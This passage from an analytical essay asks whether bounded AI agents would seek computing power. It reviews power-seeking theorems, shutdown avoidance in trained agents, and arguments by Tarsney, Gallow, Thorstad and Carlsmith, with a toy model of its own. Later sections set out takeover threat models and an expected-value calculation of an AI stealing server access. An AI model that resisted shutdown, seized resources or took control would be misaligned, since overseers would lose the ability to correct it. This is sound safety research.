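Turner and Tadepalli show that the argument about Pac-Man works for any decision rule that we can redirect by changing its goal, even if the rule isn't optimal. Let *A* and *B* now be two sets of outcomes, such as death and the two fruits. A rule is *n*-*retargetable* from *A* to *B* if we can turn each goal that makes it favor *A* into *n* goals that make it favor *B* by rearranging the goal's utilities, without ever producing the same new goal twice. Goals that make the rule favor *B* must then outnumber those that make it favor *A* by at least *n* to 1. In the Pac-Man example, *n* is 2.

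A surprising range of rules qualify. One picks the outcome with the lowest utility. Another picks at random but strongly favors better outcomes, so that with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 it picks the best about 99.3 percent of the time. A third accepts any outcome with utility above a threshold. A rule that always picks death doesn't qualify, because changing its goal doesn't change what it picks.

The most relevant rule draws *k* outcomes at random, possibly with repeats, and picks the best of them. We can think of *k* as the number of plans the agent has time to consider. If there are three outcomes, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the agent's average utility is 5 when *k* is 1, about 7.2 when *k* is 2 and about 8.3 when *k* is 3. This agent does better with more computation, and Turner and Tadepalli prove that it tends to keep Pac-Man alive whatever *k* is.

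However, *k* is a fixed part of the rule, so the agent can't choose to raise it. Adding that choice isn't easy. The theorem compares fixed sets of outcomes, or of lotteries over outcomes, and the option "consider another plan and then pick the best" isn't a fixed lottery because its outcome depends on what the agent wants.

A more basic obstacle is that these proofs also rely on counting the outcomes that each choice leaves open. In the Pac-Man game, considering a second plan opens up no new outcomes and only makes the agent more likely to pick the one it prefers. Counting outcomes can therefore show why an agent would prefer to stay alive, but not why it would think for ten minutes instead of one.

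Computation does affect which options an agent can find, as Turner and Tadepalli illustrate with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with traps and treasure. The learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no change in the rewards for treasure will make it train an agent that leaves. If an algorithm that can explore a few more rooms trains an agent to stay and collect a key, swapping the key and sword rewards will make it train an agent that leaves to find a sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to train agents that seek power.

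If they are right, the computing power that developers use for training could make AI systems more inclined to seek power. But this claim is about what better algorithms produce. The agent that never leaves the first room assigns no value to a better exploration algorithm, and the model gives it no way to request one.

### Goals that an agent learns in training

Averaging over all possible goals may seem irrelevant if training rules most of them out. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore consider only goals that fit the agent's training, meaning reward functions for which everything the agent did in training was optimal.

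Many goals can pass this test. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent learns to reach a coin that is always at the end of the level. Its behavior fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. If someone then moves the coin, the agent may run past it.

Krakovna and Kramar imagine a trained agent that enters a new situation, where it can shut down but can't return to any state it saw in training. Training places no limits on the rewards of the new states, so we can rearrange them freely. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 10 once, while another state gives 4 per visit and the agent can make the equivalent of two visits after discounting. Shutting down is better, by 10 to 8. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown is worth 4 and the other state is worth 20 in total, so the agent should stay on.

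With *n* states of this kind, every goal that favors shutdown has *n* counterparts that don't. Ignoring ties, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90 percent if there are nine such states. The result requires rewards that are never negative and an agent that gives enough weight to future rewards. To turn this fraction into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training selects a goal at random from those that fit.

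This is more realistic about where goals come from, but not about how the agent pursues them. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent follows an optimal policy for whatever goal it has learned, even if its designers didn't intend that goal. Like the agents in the earlier theorems, it would therefore gain nothing from more computation.

### From ideal agents to good approximations

A natural reply is that none of this matters much, because a good enough approximation to an ideal agent should do what the ideal agent does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are confident that if an ideal agent would find some way to strip a region of its resources, a sufficiently powerful approximation would very likely do so too, "if it could figure out how to do so". Turner and Tadepalli conjecture something similar about a series of decision rules that approach a limit. If most goals lead the limiting rule to seek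 power, they expect the same of every rule far enough along the series, under fairly mild conditions.

We can test this with *V*(*d*, *p*), the expected utility of the plan an agent finds, and *B*(*p*), the expected utility of the best possible plan. As before, *d* is the computation used for thinking, but *p* can now be any resource for carrying out the plan, including energy and matter. Suppose the agent is a good approximation, so that *V*(*d*, *p*) is never below *B*(*p*) by more than a small amount ε.

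If it gets one more unit of the resource, then

gain from the resource ≥ *B*(*p* + 1) − *B*(*p*) − ε.

The first two terms are the ideal agent's gain, so if that gain is much larger than ε, an approximate agent gains nearly as much. In the Bit Universe example, burning the two bits in region *h* raised the best possible utility from 1 to 2. An agent that always gets within 0.3 of the best possible utility would still gain at least 0.7. The inference from ideal to approximate agents works well here, provided the agent can tell that it would gain.

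The inference is weaker when the ideal agent would gain only a little. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent that doesn't care about Earth would still strip it if this yielded more resources than it used. They are replying to the claim that powerful machines would ignore Earth because there is so much more energy elsewhere, and they point out that a square meter of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day. An ideal agent would take any net gain, however small, but an agent that only comes within ε of the highest possible utility could overlook Earth if Earth's energy would add less than ε.

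Now suppose the agent gets one more unit of computation for thinking instead. Then

gain from thinking = *V*(*d* + 1, *p*) − *V*(*d*, *p*) ≤ *B*(*p*) − *V*(*d*, *p*) ≤ ε.

The agent can gain at most ε from more thinking, where ε is the gap between the agent and the ideal. Treating the agent as ideal drops ε, which still leaves a good estimate of what the agent would gain from more energy but reduces the estimated value of more thinking to zero.

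We therefore can't infer from a theorem about ideal agents that real agents would seek computing power to think with, or infer from ideal agents' indifference to it that real agents would be indifferent too.

For a particular kind of bet, though not necessarily for others, approximations eventually come to share the ideal agent's indifference to extra computation. In the original digit bet, calculating stops being worthwhile once the agent is 95 percent sure of an answer. It should then answer immediately, as the ideal agent would. We would expect this from the conjecture about series of decision rules.

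But the questions can keep getting harder, as they do for a logical inductor that is asked about a later digit every day. The agent may never be close enough to ideal on all the questions it will face.

The proviso "if it could figure out how to do so" also matters more for computing power than for energy. An agent can discover by simple trial that burning fuel makes a machine run. But it can discover that more computing power would improve its choices only by noticing its own mistakes or seeing its results improve with its hardware. A poor reasoner may do neither, even though it can have the most to gain from better thinking.

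## How to state the claim that agents converge on seeking computation

Theorems about ideal agents can't settle whether real agents would seek computing power to think with, so the claim needs a statement of its own, about bounded agents. A careful version is conditional. A bounded agent has reason to get more computing power for deliberation when:

- it is logically uncertain about something that bears on its choice;
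- at least one possible result of the extra computation would change that choice;
- its model of the world represents both of these facts, at least roughly;
- it can get the computing power in time to use it;
- the expected gain is higher than the price, which includes whatever else the agent could have done with the same resources.

Computing power is a convergent instrumental goal if all of this holds for most final goals the agent might have, in a wide range of situations.

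An agent's final goal affects whether any result of a computation would change its choice, how much it would gain from the change, and how much it would give up to run the computation. Its logical uncertainty, knowledge of itself and access to computers depend mostly on its design and circumstances. An idealized agent has no logical uncertainty, so it never meets the conditions for seeking more computation, whatever its final goal.

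*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that arguments for convergence need an account of what it is to promote a goal. Here, an action promotes a goal if it raises expected utility relative to the agent's own credences. The definition can't use objective chances instead. When an agent in the digit bet is about to say "even", its objective chance of winning is already 0 or 1, and calculating looks worthwhile only because the agent doesn't know which.

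### Cases in which the conditions fail

A reflex agent, which responds to each situation with a fixed rule, may have a lot to gain from thinking, but nothing in it represents that gain. In a 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that even a system capable of planning may not be acting on a plan in a given case. To act on a particular plan, the system must also consider that plan in its search. It may skip a plan that it would have rejected anyway, or overlook one that it would have rated highly. A system short of computing power can search fewer plans, so it is more likely to overlook the plan of getting more computing power.

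Some tasks are too easy for much thought to be worthwhile. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Improving its own mind first would delay the milk. It may be unsure which route is fastest, but if a minute of calculation would save only ten seconds of driving on average, it should set off at once.

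A deadline can weaken or strengthen an agent's reason to seek computation. In Carlsmith's example, a system has to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes. Extra computing power might help, but the system might not have time to get it by hacking. But an agent that already has a fast computer benefits from it most under a deadline, so a system that expects many ten-minute tasks has reason to get one beforehand.

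An agent may want to stay ignorant, like a reader who doesn't want to know how a crime novel ends. Such an agent has one less reason to buy a computer, but it rarely has a reason to refuse a free one, because it can leave it switched off.

Extra computing power can harm an agent when someone else predicts what it will do. In an example from Gallow, an agent wants only paperclips, and a predictor that is never wrong has analyzed its program. The predictor has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it expected the agent to hand one over later, and none otherwise. If the agent follows evidential decision theory and doesn't know the prediction, it will hand over the paperclip, because doing so is evidence that it has the 100. If it knows the prediction, handing one over would only lose it a paperclip, so it will refuse, and the predictor will have foreseen the refusal. The agent therefore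 expects 99 paperclips if it stays ignorant and none if it finds out, so it would give up 90 paperclips to stop the predictor from telling it.

The agent might also find out by simulating the predictor, a case discussed in the posts collected in LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor*. If the agent's computer ran the simulation automatically, the agent would be better off with a slower computer. An agent that could bind itself in advance to hand over the paperclip wouldn't have this problem, so the harm comes from having more computing power while being unable to keep to a plan.

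An agent that distrusts its own reasoning may similarly prefer to guess. Suppose a long calculation would give the right answer in the digit bet but has a one in ten chance of corrupting the agent's later decisions, at a loss of 500 units. Calculating is then worth 100 − 5 − 50 = 45 units, and guessing is worth 50.

The gain from computing power therefore has to include everything that follows from having it, not just better answers. Cases like these then don't refute the conditional, because they don't meet its conditions, but the conditional becomes close to a truism. Gallow makes this complaint about defining power as the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up. Such power is useful to everyone, but only in the way that free birthday candles are. The substantive part of the claim is how often agents meet the conditions.

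### A small model of how many goals qualify

The following model is an illustration and doesn't come from the literature. An agent chooses between two acts. Act A leads to outcome *x* if some logical claim is true, such as that a remote digit of pi is even, and to outcome *y* if it is false. Act B leads to outcome *z* for certain. The agent's credence in the claim is 0.5. To represent our ignorance of the agent's final goal, we draw the utilities of *x*, *y* and *z* independently from the same continuous distribution.

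The agent should choose B if *z* is the best of the three outcomes and A if *z* is the worst, whether or not the fact holds. Finding out the fact is therefore useful only if *z* ranks between *x* and *y*. For example, let *x* be worth 90 units, *z* 60 and *y* 10. Without knowing the fact, the agent should choose B and get 60. If it can find out first, it will choose A when the fact holds and B when it doesn't, which is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75. The gross value of finding out is therefore 15 units. In general, it is half the distance from *z* to the nearer of *x* and *y*.

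Each outcome is equally likely to rank in the middle, so finding out has positive gross value for one third of goals, zero for the other two thirds, and negative for none.

One third of goals is well short of most, but the same computer can serve many decisions. If the agent faces ten independent choices of this kind, the computer is useless only if it helps with none of them. It therefore has some gross value for 1 − (2/3)<sup>10</sup> of goals, or about 98 percent.

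The share of goals for which a single calculation is worth doing falls when calculating reduces utility. Suppose utilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, and each calculation reduces utility by *c* units. For *c* up to 25, this share is (1/3) × (1 − *c*/25)<sup>3</sup>.

| Price of each calculation | Share of goals, one choice | Share with at least one worthwhile calculation in ten choices |
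|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 98% |
| 1 | 29% | 97% |
| 5 | 17% | 85% |
| 10 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 25 | 0% | 0% |

If the agent has to buy the computer outright and can then use it freely, its total gain over ten choices averages about 21 units across goals. At a price of 50 units, the computer would cost more than it gains the agent under most goals.

Arbital suggests counting a strategy as convergent if it contains the best findable policy for at least 90 percent of goals, meaning utility functions that a short program can compute. Random utilities aren't the same as utilities computed by short programs, but the threshold gives a rough standard. Six choices are enough to pass it when computing is free, but ten are not enough at 5 units per calculation.

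The choices also have to be independent. An agent that faces the same three outcomes ten times ranks them the same way each time, so the share stays at one third, although that third gains ten times as much.

### Three strengths of convergence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney defines three strengths of instrumental convergence. The definitions concern an agent that maximizes expected utility, has a randomly generated utility function, and must choose between two positions, one of which has more of something, such as power. That thing is *weakly* convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the position with more of it as the one with less, *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the position with more, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent is almost certain to. Each condition must hold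 for every probability distribution over utility functions that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no assignment of utilities, and gives zero probability to complete indifference.

A *lottery* is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and an agent has more power in Tarsney's sense if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, the preference for it is strictly convergent. If the additional lotteries surround the other position's lotteries in every direction, the preference is absolutely convergent. Tarsney also compares positions after relabeling their outcomes, so that a choice between an apple and a pear counts as equal to a choice between a cherry and a plum. Under this comparison, containing the other position's lotteries gives only weak convergence, and surrounding them gives only strict convergence.

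Tarsney uses one argument for both information and better thinking. Cognitive improvements let an agent extract more information from its evidence, and by the reasoning behind Good's theorem, free information never removes any of the lotteries available to the agent. But for a logically omniscient agent, better thinking doesn't add any lotteries either. To apply the argument to a bounded agent, we have to describe the lotteries using the agent's own credences.

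In the small model, the agent can at first get an even chance of *x* and *y*, *z* for certain, or a random mixture of these. Once it can learn the fact, it can also get an even chance of *x* and *z*, or of *y* and *z*. Free computing is strictly convergent here because it adds new lotteries and keeps all the old ones, but it isn't absolutely convergent, because an agent that likes *z* best gains nothing. If indifferent agents toss a coin, two thirds of random agents will take the computing: the third that gains from it and half of the rest.

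The strongest version of the claim holds for some other decisions. Suppose each of three buttons produces a different outcome, and the result of a long calculation determines which button does what. Before calculating, the agent has equal credence in each arrangement, so every button gives it an equal chance of each outcome. Afterward, it can choose the outcome it wants. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the three outcomes gains from this, so free computing is absolutely convergent here. The strongest version holds because the agent has no safe option like act B, whose result it already knows.

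Tarsney's argument implies that an agent in the button case would also accept a small enough risk or loss to be able to calculate. How small depends on the agent's goal, and no single limit applies to all agents. In the small model with uniform utilities, only 17 percent of random agents would give up 5 units to compute, so computing on those terms isn't even weakly convergent.

We also can't guarantee that any particular share of agents would give something up to learn the fact. Suppose the distribution favors agents for whom one outcome is wonderful and the others are almost equally bad. When *z* ranks in the middle, it is still nearly as bad as the worst outcome, so learning the fact is worth almost nothing. By making the bad outcomes close enough in value, we can make the share of agents that would give up any given amount as close to zero as we like.

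Tarsney's main negative result, which has a similar source, is that no complete ranking of positions can predict which of any two a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should take the first position, where it can rule out the bad outcome, which would still have a 1/12 chance in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/4 rather than 1/9.

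The same obstacle applies to comparing computing power with other resources. If a faster computer would let an agent avoid one disaster, and more energy would triple the odds of any outcome it chose, the agent's probable choice between them depends on how it values outcomes in general. Convergence can support a prediction that agents will take free computing power in many situations, but not that they will prefer it to whatever else they could have.

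### Goals that include the thinking itself

Gallow is more skeptical than Tarsney, partly because they make different assumptions about what agents can care about. In the small model, *x* is worth the same whether or not the agent calculated first. Gallow argues that real agents may care about everything that happens on the way to an outcome. For example, an agent whose goal is to dance might resent every minute it spends upgrading its processor. If we sample desires at random, we should sample these preferences too.

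With desires sampled this way, an agent facing a single decision is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. But Gallow finds three biases. If utilities follow a normal distribution, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many simple cases, it is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them. And in a series of decisions, it tends to prefer options that allow more choices later. For example, if it is offered one prize a day for ten days and can take only one, the first prize has only a one in ten chance of being the one it wants most.

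Gallow thinks that cognitive enhancement, if anything, leaves more to chance, because the agent can't tell in advance what it will choose once it is smarter. This would make random agents a little less likely to pursue enhancement. The bias toward later choices can have the opposite effect, since an agent that learns the answer before acting can choose accordingly.

Suppose the small model treats *x*, *y* and *z* after a calculation as different outcomes from *x*, *y* and *z* without one. If all six utilities are independent and uniform, calculating without a penalty is better than not calculating for about 53 percent of goals and worse for the other 47 percent. The chance to choose after seeing the result still favors calculating, but only slightly. A penalty of 5 units for calculating would bring the share in favor below half.

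Whether this is the right model depends on how many goals include preferences about thinking. The original model is more suitable for goals such as winning chess games or making paperclips, which include no such preferences. But Gallow's assumption is a fair challenge to anyone who claims to know nothing about the agent's goals, because ruling out preferences about thinking is already a claim about those goals.

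Gallow also distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Some reply that a superintelligence would face few drawbacks in acquiring resources and enhancing its cognition. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply also assumes something about its desires.

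### How much the argument for catastrophe needs

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad distinguishes three claims about convergence. *Goal Realization* says that certain things would help agents with a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* says that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* adds that they would do so to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the usual case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because Thorstad cares about other things too.

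The small model supports Goal Realization for computing power and, when the price is low enough, Goal Pursuit. It doesn't include people whom the agent might harm to get a computer, so it can't support the catastrophic version.

Thorstad considers an informal argument for that version, which is that developers will soon build many systems with the wrong goals. The goals would have to be badly wrong, since a system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. The best-known examples of badly wrong goals come from simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model could recognize a monstrous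 plan in conversation, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do during a long task.

Thorstad's objections to the power-seeking theorems are stronger, and one also applies to the small model. Turner and colleagues showed that agents tend to avoid shutdown because it is a single state with no way out. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep forever. By the same counting argument, most agents should prefer Dreamland to the rest of the world. If that seems absurd, the number of states can't be what matters. Likewise, adding hundreds of choices about which sheep to count could raise the small model's 98 percent almost to 100. The computer would then have some value for nearly every goal, but that value might be tiny.

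Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an agent from facts about most rearrangements of its utilities. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 isn't just lucky that those values aren't swapped. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) applies this to AI designers, arguing that we want to know what will happen given the judgment people use in building AI, not what would happen if they used none. Carlsmith grants part of this in an earlier version of his essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), which counts seeking to self-improve as a form of power-seeking. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to expect a particular car to break down. Whether developers can select an AI's motives as reliably as engineers arrange car parts is an open empirical question.

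Carlsmith has the best reply to Thorstad. Whether an AI would "go rogue" depends on how much it values the power it could get, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how likely it is to fail, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be if it didn't try. Suppose extra computing power is worth 20 units to an agent that could steal the use of a server. If it has a 90 percent chance of success and would lose 200 units if it failed, the theft is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −2 units. At 95 percent, it is worth 9. But if the agent can rent the same computing power for 5 units, renting is worth 15, and theft is worth more than that only when it is nearly certain to succeed.

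An AI that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways would have little reason to fear failure, and could probably find a route that avoids whatever it is unwilling to do. Even a slight preference for having the power could then be enough to motivate a takeover, so a weak form of convergence would have the same effect as Thorstad's strong one. Tarsney reaches a similar view through formal analysis, concluding that most agents that maximize expected utility would be tempted by nearly absolute power unless their alternatives were already very good or seeking it had very serious drawbacks.

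The reply therefore depends on whether any AI will be in such a position. Carlsmith finds this "disturbingly plausible" if AI capabilities advance extremely fast. But he thinks it is far from certain, because the first superintelligence would share the world with many slightly weaker systems, some of them working to restrain it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also think that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as a state can seek power without destroying its rivals.

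An AI that could easily take over the world would give up almost nothing to get computers, so little would deter it from getting them. But it would probably already reason very well, so if it seized the world's data centers, it might do so mainly for reasons other than thinking.
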